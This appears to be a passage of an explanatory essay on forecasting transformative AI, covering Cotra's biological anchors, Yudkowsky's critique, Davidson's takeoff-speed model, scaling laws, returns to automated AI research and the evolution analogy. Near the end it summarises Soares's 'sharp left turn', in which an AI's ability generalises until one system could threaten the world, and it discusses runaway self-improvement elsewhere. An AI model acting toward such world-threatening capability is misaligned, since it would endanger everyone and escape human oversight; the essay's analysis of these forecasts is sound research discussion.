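In 2020 Cotra tried to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. She needed to know how much computation the training would take. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 of them.

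Nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would need, so Cotra started from the human brain, the one general intelligence that exists. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, she treated the brain as a proof of concept. If a certain amount of computation was enough to "train" it, a similar amount might be enough to train an AI. But it is unclear what counts as training a brain, so Cotra used six answers, which she called biological anchors.

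The lifetime anchor counts the computation one human brain performs as a person grows up. At 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate for the human brain, that comes to about 10^24 operations by age 30. Another anchor uses the size of the human genome. Three more assume an artificial network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and differ in how long the network must run before it gets feedback on its performance.

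The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. Cotra assumed about 10^21 animals were alive at any time. Nearly all of them were tiny, so she gave the average animal the computing power of a nematode, a worm that may have only about 300 neurons. Her median estimate was 10^41 operations. Neurons have existed for at least 600 million years, or about 2 × 10^16 seconds, so this works out to roughly 5,000 operations a second per animal.

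The step from apes to humans accounts for almost none of this total. If 100,000 hominins had been alive throughout the last six million years, each with a brain as powerful as ours, together they would have performed about 2 × 10^34 operations, or one five-millionth of the total. The evolution anchor therefore estimates how much computation it would take to search for intelligence from scratch, and doesn't show whether that step was sudden.

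Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10%, and reserved another 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were too low. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), her median date for transformative AI was 2052. She put the chance that it would arrive by 2031 at 10%, and the chance that it would still not exist in 2100 at slightly more than 20%. Even the evolution anchor alone implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century, partly because she expected better algorithms to cut the requirement to about 10^36 operations by 2100.

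Some readers used the evolution anchor as an upper limit, reasoning that developers who understood nothing about minds could still rerun evolution on a computer. But Cotra's estimate covers only the animals' brains, and a rerun would also have to simulate the world they lived in. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects estimates of how much computation this would add. One critic thought it would add too little to change the total, another estimated that simulating the whole Earth would take 10^45 operations, and a third estimated 10^60 for simulating individual molecules.

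Accounting for luck could also raise the compute estimate by as much as a factor of a million, because a single rerun of evolution would probably fail if most planets like ours never produce intelligent life. But evolution is a very inefficient way to search, so the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3%.

The upper limit could be anywhere between 10^41 and 10^60, a range too wide to be much use, but this uncertainty barely affects Cotra's central forecast. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that a model using only the most plausible anchor, based on the human brain, gives nearly the same dates.

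### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021, Yudkowsky criticised the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary conversation with several generations of forecasters. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the thinking people do. One forecaster is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. He predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Another, unnamed, calculated in about 2006 that evolution had used roughly 10^43 operations, and concluded that AI was a long way off. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated their mistake with a different biological quantity.

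Yudkowsky's main argument was that brains and AI systems use computation in very different ways. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. We know enough about food, neurons and transistors to see why that comparison is useless. He thought that if we also knew how brains and future AIs think, comparing their computation would look just as useless. The amount of computation an AI needs falls as its developers learn more.

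He also doubted that better algorithms can be treated as a steady reduction in the computation needed. Cotra assumed that they would halve it every two to three years. If the same rate had held from 2006 to 2021, researchers using 2006 methods could have matched any 2021 AI with about 50 times as much computing power. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers, and extra computing power often helped little.

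For people who insisted on using biology, Yudkowsky suggested a range between two bad anchors. Someone in 1960 with unlimited computing power might have had to rerun evolution, which would take 10^43 operations. As knowledge grows, the computation required falls towards what it takes to run one brain. He thought that gradient descent had already reduced it by ten orders of magnitude, and that further discoveries would reduce it again.

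### Replies from Open Philanthropy and others

A colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy replied that the anchors were mainly useful for setting rough limits. Cotra had written that by the time developers could afford the route she described, somebody would plausibly have taken it or found a cheaper one. Her model therefore required only that engineers could use computation about as well as nature did, even if AI did not resemble a brain or evolution. Her colleague thought they probably could.

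He also answered the comparison with 20 watts. He would take electrical power seriously as an anchor if AI had improved systematically as it used more power, and if machines had matched insects at around the power an insect uses. He thought the evidence for computation did look roughly like this. This is a good reply, because developers had repeatedly made better systems by using more computation, so computation was at least the right kind of quantity to measure.

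Yudkowsky also disputed the idea of a rough limit. He suspected that if developers scaled up GPT's design to the size Cotra thought comparable to a brain, it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. In that case, her route might not lead to human-level AI however much computing power developers used. By 2026, Alexander judged that progress had mostly continued to follow computing power and that no new approach had replaced deep learning. But he thought Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI sooner than Cotra's model predicted.

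The replies show less about the evolution anchor than about the other anchors. One commenter argued that if $1,000 bought a student as much computation as evolution used, AI would surely be less likely to be centuries away. Another answered that making computation that cheap would probably be much harder than building AI. The anchor gives some reason to doubt that AI is centuries away, provided computing keeps getting cheaper, but it is little help in choosing between 2030 and 2050.

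### Was Yudkowsky consistent?

Yudkowsky had argued in 2013 that human intelligence can't be extremely hard to produce if natural selection managed it. In the 2021 dialogue, he has Moravec make a similar argument. Moravec calls evolution "a blind alien god with zero foresight" and points out that it still turned a chimpanzee's brain into a general intelligence by accident. He infers that engineers with as much computing power shouldn't find it very hard to do the same. Yudkowsky replies that by this reasoning, supercomputers should already be better at matching the agility and vision of spiders.

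These positions are compatible. Evolution's success can show that the problem doesn't require extraordinary cleverness without showing how much computing power it requires or when somebody will solve it. The small-change claim is also unaffected, because it isn't about how much computation AI needs.

Yudkowsky's conversion of evolutionary time into engineering time, in his cake-and-icing argument and again in September 2021, is harder to defend. He could reply that he compared two stages of the same process, so, unlike Cotra, he did not need to know how many years of evolution equal one year of engineering. But both conversions assume that engineers outpace evolution by the same factor at every stage, and his own argument that evolution and engineering work very differently is a reason to doubt this. His objection to Cotra therefore weakens his estimates of how long the last stage would take,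 but not his claims about which minds are possible.

### Davidson's gap

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) extended Cotra's model to estimate how long takeoff would last. Its main new quantity was the effective-compute gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks than AI that can readily do 20% of them. Davidson counted AI as "readily" able to do a task if organisations that prioritised it could profitably put the AI to work on that task within a year.

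The choice of 20% was somewhat arbitrary. Davidson thought 5% could reflect a single success such as self-driving cars, and that by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. He estimated that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

He guessed that, with 2020 algorithms, it would take 10^36 operations to train AI that could do all tasks and 10^32 to train AI that could do 20% of them. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

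The next step is to estimate how quickly developers would cross the gap. The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three things:

effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Because these multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson expected investors to "wake up" to AI's potential when it could automate about 6% of tasks. From then on, leaving aside the effects of automation, he assumed roughly the following growth:

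| Input | Growth after investors "wake up" |
| --- | --- |
| World spending on computation | doubles about every 3 years |
| Share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run | triples every year until it reaches a limit |
| Operations per dollar | doubles about every 3 years at first, then faster |
| Software efficiency | doubles about every 2.2 years |

In a simple version of the model, developers can quickly gain one order of magnitude by giving the largest training run a bigger share of the existing chips, and everything else adds about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Crossing a wide gap of four orders of magnitude then takes (4 − 1)/0.4, or 7.5 years, while crossing a narrow gap of two takes (2 − 1)/0.4, or 2.5 years. The quick gain covers half of the narrow gap but only a quarter of the wide one.

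### How partial automation speeds up the crossing

So far, this assumes that nobody uses the new AI systems to improve AI. If AI can do half the tasks in a research project, people can concentrate on the other half and get at least twice as much done. There may also be many more AIs than people, which raises output further until the tasks that still need people hold everything up. Davidson had little evidence about how severe these bottlenecks would be, but his best guess gives the following range:

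| Share of tasks automated | Smallest increase in output | Largest increase in output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.25 times | about 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

If the automated share of research rises evenly from 20% to 100% as developers cross the gap, and progress speeds up only by the smallest amount in the table, they would cross it roughly 2.5 times as fast as without AI. When AI does 60% of the tasks, for example, the next small part of the gap takes 40% as long. The share of tasks left to people falls evenly from 80% to 0%, so it averages 40%, and the whole crossing takes 40% as long.

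Davidson's simulations also gave a speed-up of about 2.5, although they allow for larger increases in output and for research becoming harder. Dividing the earlier results by 2.5 gives three years for the wide gap and one year for the narrow one. One year is probably too short, because developers cross much of the narrow gap by using more of the existing chips, and automation does not speed that up in the same way.

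The full model includes more delays and bottlenecks. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 12 years without automation and about five with it. He then ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs, and the median was 2.9 years. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. The median is shorter than five years partly because he rejected combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. Rejecting them reduced the typical gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

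Early automation also makes human-level AI arrive sooner. Davidson's median date for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than the date he took from Cotra's model. A narrow gap makes takeoff shorter but can delay it. If AI that can do everything needs a fixed amount of computation, then with a narrow gap, AI good enough to help with research arrives only shortly before it and has less time to speed up progress.

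The amount of compute needed to train AI that can do everything also affects takeoff. When Davidson lowered the median requirement to about 10^31 operations, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years. A lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap, and developers can increase their spending faster when they start from a small amount.

### What chimpanzees and rats contributed

Davidson gives his reasoning for the gap in his full *Takeoff speeds report*, where he weighted eight kinds of evidence from 1 to 5. He gave differences between animal brains a 2 and the relationship between brain size and IQ among people a 3. Together these make up 5 of the 26 points he assigned, so brain comparisons influenced his estimate of the gap but did not determine it.

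Davidson started by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times as large, and he supposed that they might also use their neurons three times as well, which would make them roughly ten times as powerful. A network ten times as large usually needs ten times as much training data, and processing each piece of data takes ten times as much computation, so training takes 100 times as much. But a person with a larger brain doesn't live through more years of experience. If AI training resembles childhood in this respect, the increase is only tenfold. So if the difference between chimpanzees and humans is enough to cross the gap, the gap is one or two orders of magnitude.

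Davidson then made the same comparison with rats, whose brains have about a hundredth as many synapses as ours. Allowing for better organisation and a longer human childhood, he got a gap of roughly four to six orders of magnitude. This assumes that rats could do 20% of human cognitive tasks if they had been selected for it, an assumption he thought was "not crazy".

The comparison with rats brings Christiano's different-target claim into the model. Real rats and chimpanzees can do hardly any office work, but the relevant comparison is with an animal that evolution had selected for it. If such an animal could do a fifth of the work with a rat-sized brain, there is a wide gap between the compute needed for that fifth and the compute needed for all of it, and useful AI will exist for years before it can do everything. The gap is narrow if the animal would need something close to a human brain.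 In the simple version of the model, without automation, a gap of one order of magnitude takes a little over a year to cross, and a gap of six takes 12.5 years.

Davidson took the third comparison, between people, largely from Christiano. He estimated from studies of brain volume that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase takes about 24 such steps, which would add around 110 points. Going from an IQ of 45 to 155 seemed enough to cross the gap, so this again suggests one or two orders of magnitude. The calculation extends a weak relationship far beyond the range of measured brains, as Christiano's estimate for chimpanzees did in 2021.

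Davidson found the comparison with chimpanzees more plausible than the one with rats, but he thought all such comparisons make the gap look too narrow because AI is uneven in a way that animals and people are not. A cheap calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 cannot do in their head. Evidence from AI systems suggested a gap of about five orders of magnitude. For example, language models seemed likely to master some tests with about 10,000 times less training computation than others.

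Evidence about brains therefore lowered his estimate. His best guess was a compromise of four orders of magnitude, because he thought a gap below two didn't fit the way AI systems improve with more training and a gap much above five didn't fit what he knew about brain size in humans and chimpanzees.

### The small-change claim as a number

In Davidson's terms, someone who thinks AI will repeat the small change that separated humans from chimpanzees expects a narrow gap in effective compute. If making a mind three times as large and three times as efficient takes it from being able to do less than 20% of human work to being able to do all of it, the gap is at most one or two orders of magnitude. Size and organisation both count as effective compute in the model, so this estimate doesn't depend on which mattered more.

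In principle, one could measure the gap before AI finishes crossing it. If the share of tasks AI can do rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute, that amount is 40 percentage points for a gap of two orders of magnitude, 20 for a gap of four, and 10 for a gap of eight. Two observers who infer different gaps from the chimpanzee comparison could therefore make different predictions about the next generation of AI systems. In practice this would be difficult, since Davidson acknowledged that nobody had a straightforward way to measure what share of the world's cognitive tasks AI can do.

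This version of the claim leaves out part of what Yudkowsky meant. Davidson assumed that research improves software continuously, whereas Yudkowsky thought that an AI might hardly work until developers found a missing component. Finding it could close even a wide gap very quickly. Davidson estimated about a 6% chance of a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. He added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly to account for such jumps.

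### Revised inputs

The largest known error in these models concerns algorithms. According to Cotra's main source, the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly practise on a system that doesn't exist yet. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model.

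In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with newer data from Epoch AI. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. Their estimates for spending and the price of computation were fairly close, but they had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and algorithms had instead become three times as efficient. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, its forecast for human-level AI moved to 2030.

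These corrections shorten both the wait for takeoff and takeoff itself. At 3.6-fold growth a year, developers take about 7.2 years to cross a gap of four orders of magnitude, and at 10.7-fold growth they take 3.9. Neither figure includes automated research, which models from 2025 onwards cover in more detail. The faster rate may not last, because developers can't keep increasing their spending or the length of training runs indefinitely. The width of the gap, the only part of the calculation that depends on the comparison with apes, has to be estimated separately. If it is eight orders of magnitude instead of four, developers would need almost eight years to cross it even at the faster rate.

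## Why did arguments about language models come to rest on other evidence?

In 2023 Davidson used chimpanzees and rats to help estimate how far AI still had to go. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) try to forecast what would happen once AI could do all of an AI company's research. They write that Yudkowsky's 2013 paper drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, whereas theirs concentrates on recent machine learning. They don't criticise the older evidence.

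The main inputs to other takeoff models of 2025 and 2026 also don't depend on a view about apes. The *Takeoff Forecast* for AI 2027, a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, starts from AI that can do the job of the best human coder. The forecasters estimate how long people alone would take to reach each later milestone, then shorten that time to allow for AI's help. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the same group, the AI Futures Project, covers progress from the automation of coding to superintelligence. Its announcement discusses forecasts anchored to the brain's computing power only as one of several alternative methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Hanson, Christiano and Yudkowsky but doesn't discuss chimpanzees, brains or human evolution.

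Some modellers who don't mention apes may still find the comparison persuasive but have no use for it in an equation. The modellers are also asking a different question from Yudkowsky's. In 2008 no AI was close to human ability, so he needed some other reason to think that a small improvement in design could have enormous effects. A model that begins when AI can already replace AI researchers starts after the stage that the comparison with apes was meant to illustrate.

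### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula for how a system's performance changes with its size, its training data and the computation that goes into training it. Researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find one in 2022, and Cunningham and colleagues still treat it as the basic law. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model guesses the next piece of text:

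loss = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and *D* is the number of pieces of text in the training data. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, the loss is about 1.94. Ten times as much computation allows *N* and *D* each to be about 3.2 times as large, and the loss falls to about 1.86.

Researchers can train hundreds of networks that differ only in size, which gives much better evidence about the effect of size than comparisons with apes can. In human evolution, brain size, brain organisation and culture all changed together in a single lineage, and nobody can rerun that history with one of them held fixed.

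To measure ability rather than loss, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. They estimate that the index rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training computation (about 6.5 points for each increase by a factor of *e*). The gain per tenfold increase has been nearly constant over many orders of magnitude. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* likewise treats scaling laws as an improvement on older economic models of an intelligence explosion, which used a single equation to describe how machines improve themselves.

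What AI can do in the world could still change suddenly even if its score on an index rises in a straight line. In experiments by Herrmann and colleagues, toddlers and chimpanzees got almost the same share of physical trials right, and nobody could have predicted the moon landing from those scores. Scaling laws also describe the kinds of network people have already trained. Yudkowsky feared that somebody would find a component that current designs lack, and a curve measured without that component can't show what adding it would do.

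The newer models mostly leave out this possibility. Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI by as much as it has recently. They acknowledge that their model excludes radically new forms of progress and therefore underestimates the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions. The small-change claim is about one such outcome, so their model can't count as evidence against it.

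### Abilities in a different order

Animals could see, move about and find food for hundreds of millions of years before any of them had language. Language models wrote fluent essays and working code while robots still had trouble with housework. This makes it hard to say which animal a given AI system resembles, since it is far worse than a chimpanzee at some tasks and far better than most people at others.

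The unevenness continues within AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent systems generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster. The same systems often fail at complex debugging.

Their model allows for this by separating narrow abilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. AI could therefore get rapidly better at writing algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and other work that is easy to check, while most of the economy changed slowly. In Yudkowsky's account of human evolution, by contrast, selection for a few skills also produced the ability to do chemistry and nuclear physics.

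He could reply that such a leap may still be coming. Cunningham and colleagues themselves suggest that a narrow system might discover a much more efficient way of learning, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. The unusual order of AI's abilities is a good reason to distrust attempts to place AI on a scale from rats to humans, but it is weaker evidence about whether one further change could make AI much more general.

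It is also unclear how much this influenced the modellers. Davidson had worried about it in 2023, arguing that animals and people have less uneven abilities than AI, but he kept the animal comparisons and gave them less weight.

### Measuring how much AI helps with AI research

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky could only speculate about when AI would begin to help build better AI. AI companies now publish figures on this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company where people at first wrote the code themselves, then used chatbots to write short snippets, and from 2025 could have coding agents write whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic's AI, Claude, writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before Anthropic previewed its coding agent.

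According to an OpenAI chart, the typical researcher there used almost nothing per day on coding agents in February 2026 and roughly $600 worth per day by late August. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who discusses the chart on his blog, guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

These figures measure how much researchers use AI, not how much faster research goes. Suppose writing code takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI removes 80% of that work. The researcher saves 32% of the working week and gets about 1.5 times as much done. The gain could be smaller if checking the AI's code takes time, or larger if faster coding makes new kinds of experiment worthwhile.

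Direct estimates of the gain vary. Technical workers in one survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain, approximately, for themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite both and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People can badly misjudge their own gains, and an influential 2025 study found that AI had made software engineers less productive.

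Anthropic has also compared how well Claude and human researchers choose the next step in a research project. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Anthropic and OpenAI produced their own figures and have reasons to make their products look useful. But these figures concern AI research directly, whereas human evolution is relevant to it only if several disputed assumptions hold.

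### The returns parameter

Earlier in 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, had argued that AI might improve faster and faster through better software, without new chips. They called this a software intelligence explosion. Whether it would happen depends mainly on what Davidson and Houlden call *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

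Software is twice as efficient if the same chips can do twice as much with it, and cumulative effort is all the research anyone has done so far. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple to make software twice as efficient.

The dividing line is 1. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency means that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easy improvements are gone, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. With twice as many researchers at work, the time it takes changes as follows:

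time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Davidson and Houlden's version also accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or getting in each other's way. This reduces the change from one doubling to the next, whether that change is an increase or a decrease.

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes one month. This is close to their middle estimates, since efficiency has recently doubled about every seven months and they expect full automation to make that about eight times faster at first.

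| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 months | 43 years | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 36 days | 4.8 months | 2 years |
| 1 | 1 month | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 27 days | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 21 days | 1.3 days | 3.3 months |

At the recent pace, software would take six years to double in efficiency ten times, which would make it about 1,000 times as efficient. With *r* at 0.8, progress slows down from the first month onwards, but the ten doublings still take only two years. So whether *r* is above or below 1 matters less over the first few doublings than one might expect, and the initial speed-up matters a great deal.

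When *r* is above 1, the formula makes software infinitely efficient within a finite time, so Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling on efficiency. They lower *r* by a fixed amount each time efficiency doubles, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, or about 33 doublings, an *r* that starts at 1.2 falls below 1 after five or six doublings. Progress would accelerate until software was almost 50 times as efficient as at the start, then slow gradually.

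Yudkowsky asked the same question about hominin brains in 2013, when he considered using gains in intelligence to produce further gains. *r* takes the place of γ in the equation for that idea. Software is easier to study because people have measured both its efficiency and the resources spent improving it, while nobody has a unit for the intelligence of *Homo erectus*.

### Estimating returns

Cunningham and colleagues show how to estimate the return to research from the growth rates of research effort and software efficiency. If both grow steadily, the return is the logarithm of the factor by which efficiency grows each year, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which effort grows. AI companies have recently doubled or tripled their staff each year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so they assume that effort triples annually. They also assume that efficiency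 triples, which makes the return exactly 1.

Estimates of the gain in efficiency range widely, and the return changes with them:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research if effort triples every year |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 |

The estimates don't all measure the same thing. The lowest comes from small networks, some cover only the initial training on text, and the highest covers the whole process of making a model. But the prediction that AI research would speed up or slow down once AI did all of it depends on which estimate is used.

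Davidson and Houlden estimate that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating after full automation. The fossil evidence Yudkowsky cited isn't enough to distinguish a γ of 0.9 from one of 1.1, and the software data aren't yet enough to distinguish those values of *r*. The fossil record will hardly improve, but companies could resolve much of the uncertainty about software by publishing their research spending and the computation used to train their models.

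### Scarce compute for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training networks, and twice as many researchers with the same chips can't run twice as many tests. In Davidson and Houlden's model, research depends on thinking and on compute for experiments:

research = (thinking)^α × (compute)^(1−α)

If α is 0.5, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding compute produces only 1.41 times as much research. The value of *r* shrinks in proportion to α, so an *r* that would be 2 with unlimited compute falls to 1.

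This formula may still overstate the effect of extra thinking, because it assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of chips. Suppose research were instead 2/(1/thinking + 1/compute), with both inputs starting at 1. With compute fixed, ten times as much thinking would produce 1.8 times as much research. No amount of thinking could more than double research, so a software intelligence explosion would end very soon after it began.

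Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, and the final training of its models took 10%. That share doesn't measure how well better ideas could replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from how companies responded to changes in wages and chip prices, but their results were inconclusive. A direct test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress, but it would be expensive.

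A smaller experiment suggests that AI agents doing research can also run out of ideas. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% speed-up, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' result comes from one run on one task, so it is weak evidence about a whole company.

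Some better algorithms also work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss an extreme version in which an improved algorithm helps only if training compute grows too, so progress would stop once a company could not get more chips. They also give a reason to doubt that this limit is fixed. Companies have had more compute every year, so they have looked for algorithms that would use it. If their compute stopped growing, they might find others that made better use of small training runs.

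### Competing forecasts

Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that software progress alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress ten. These are years of total progress at recent rates, three of which equal six years of software progress. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and caution against putting much faith in the specific numbers.

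Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency. AI 2027 forecast a larger gain. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate that its scenario fits six years of progress into eight months, and they put the chance of anything faster at about 20%.

The AI 2027 forecasters have since moved towards later dates. Lifland lengthened his timelines somewhat after criticism, according to a May 2025 note in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*. In December, the AI Futures Project's new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because the project now expected less help from AI before then.

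METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives similarly dramatic results without a sudden final step. The model is much simpler, with 8 adjustable inputs compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. Its median date for AI to do more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035, even if AI never fully automates coding or becomes better than people at choosing experiments.

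These forecasts are mostly about the future, but Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI progress is already strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. A tenfold gain in software efficiency adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the return to research is 1, progress sustains its own acceleration when those 15 points raise research effort more than tenfold, which means each point must raise it by roughly 15%.

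They then compare this threshold with what Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. If staff are now four times as productive, each point raised productivity by about 9%, well below the 15% threshold. Research also depends on things other than staff, so total research effort probably grew by less.

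But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the first eight points brought no benefit and the last eight brought the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight was worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. If the gain were twofold, each would be worth 9%. Two of the paper's authors write in a note for METR (2026) that the most uncertain link in the model is how much improvements in AI speed up algorithmic progress, and that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

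### Where brains still set the limits

Davidson and Houlden still use the human brain in their forecast to help guess how efficient software can become. They suppose that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes about 10^28 operations. A human brain performs about 10^24 while a person grows up, the figure Cotra used for her lifetime anchor. Software could therefore become about 10,000 times as efficient before it learned as efficiently as a person does.

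If human learning were the ceiling, software could improve by only four orders of magnitude, or about 13 doublings. Acceleration would be brief, because an *r* that starts at 1.2 would fall below 1 after only two doublings. Davidson and Houlden think the ceiling is much further away, at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, but their estimate of how far software could surpass the brain is mostly guesswork. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them says he interviewed people about how much more efficient than a brain software could become, and had others review the answers. He accepts that his range may be too narrow, and that a wider one would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

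AI 2027 also measures superhuman ability on a human scale. It defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over a typical one at an AI company. Davidson used a similar method in 2023, when he estimated the effect of a larger brain from differences in IQ. Differences among people have partly replaced differences between species as evidence, but extrapolating from them far beyond the range of living people is no safer than it was then.

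Evolution is also relevant to the figure of 10^24 operations, because that figure leaves out everything that happened before birth. A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, which Cotra put at 10^41 operations in her evolution anchor. The human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so evolution can't have supplied most of what an adult knows. But it could have supplied an unusually efficient way of learning. If that was hard to find, AI researchers may need far more effort to match it than the gap between 10^28 and 10^24 suggests.

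## How do those who still argue from human evolution apply it to language models?

Most forecasters turned to data about AI itself, but a few people still argued from human evolution. They had to decide whether the argument applied to language models, which were already improving quickly, or only to a design that nobody had built yet.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that AI would at some point take a "sharp left turn". He meant that a system would start to work very well in fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, until a single AI could threaten the whole world. He did not expect developers to have trained the system for its most impressive feats, just as evolution had not selected humans for rocket engineering before they reached the moon.

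Soares's "sharp left turn" does not require an AI to redesign itself. He pointed out that people far outstrip other animals even though they can't redesign their own brains. In 2008 Yudkowsky had put more weight on self-improvement than on the gap between chimpanzees and humans, whereas Soares uses that gap as his model for what AI will do.

He thought that many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately, just as arithmetic works for apples and everything else. If developers push a system far enough, it should therefore develop general ability, as human ancestors did even though evolution has no foresight. This is a reason to expect general ability eventually, but it doesn't show that the change would be fast. A system could learn the general lessons gradually, becoming slightly better at everything with each one.

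When people told Soares that some larger organisation would have a slightly worse AI first, he answered that humans had "sharply kinked" the curves for airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity. Critics credit culture for such changes, and these measures support their view as much as his, because *Homo sapiens* spent more than 99.9% of its existence unable to fly. Soares mentioned the objection about culture but chose not to argue with it.

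He also acknowledged that his forecast is hard to test. He thought most of the advance evidence about the problem was already available, so people who doubted him in 2022 would probably keep doubting until it was too late. He could imagine changing his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, but he did not name those levels beforehand and hoped to recognise them when he saw them.

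### Pope's explanation of the human leap

In April 2023 Pope developed the objection about culture into a full argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what each generation learns is lost when it dies. Only its genes carry over, and natural selection changes those very slowly. Humans also pass some of what they learn to their children.

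To show how much this matters, Pope supposed that a brain adjusts itself twice a second. At that rate, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. These are guesses, and nobody knows how many adjustments to a brain equal one generation of selection. But even if the ratio were a thousand times smaller, culture would still advance about 100 times as fast.

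On this account, human brains improved smoothly, but the improvement made little difference until culture let people build on what earlier generations had learned.

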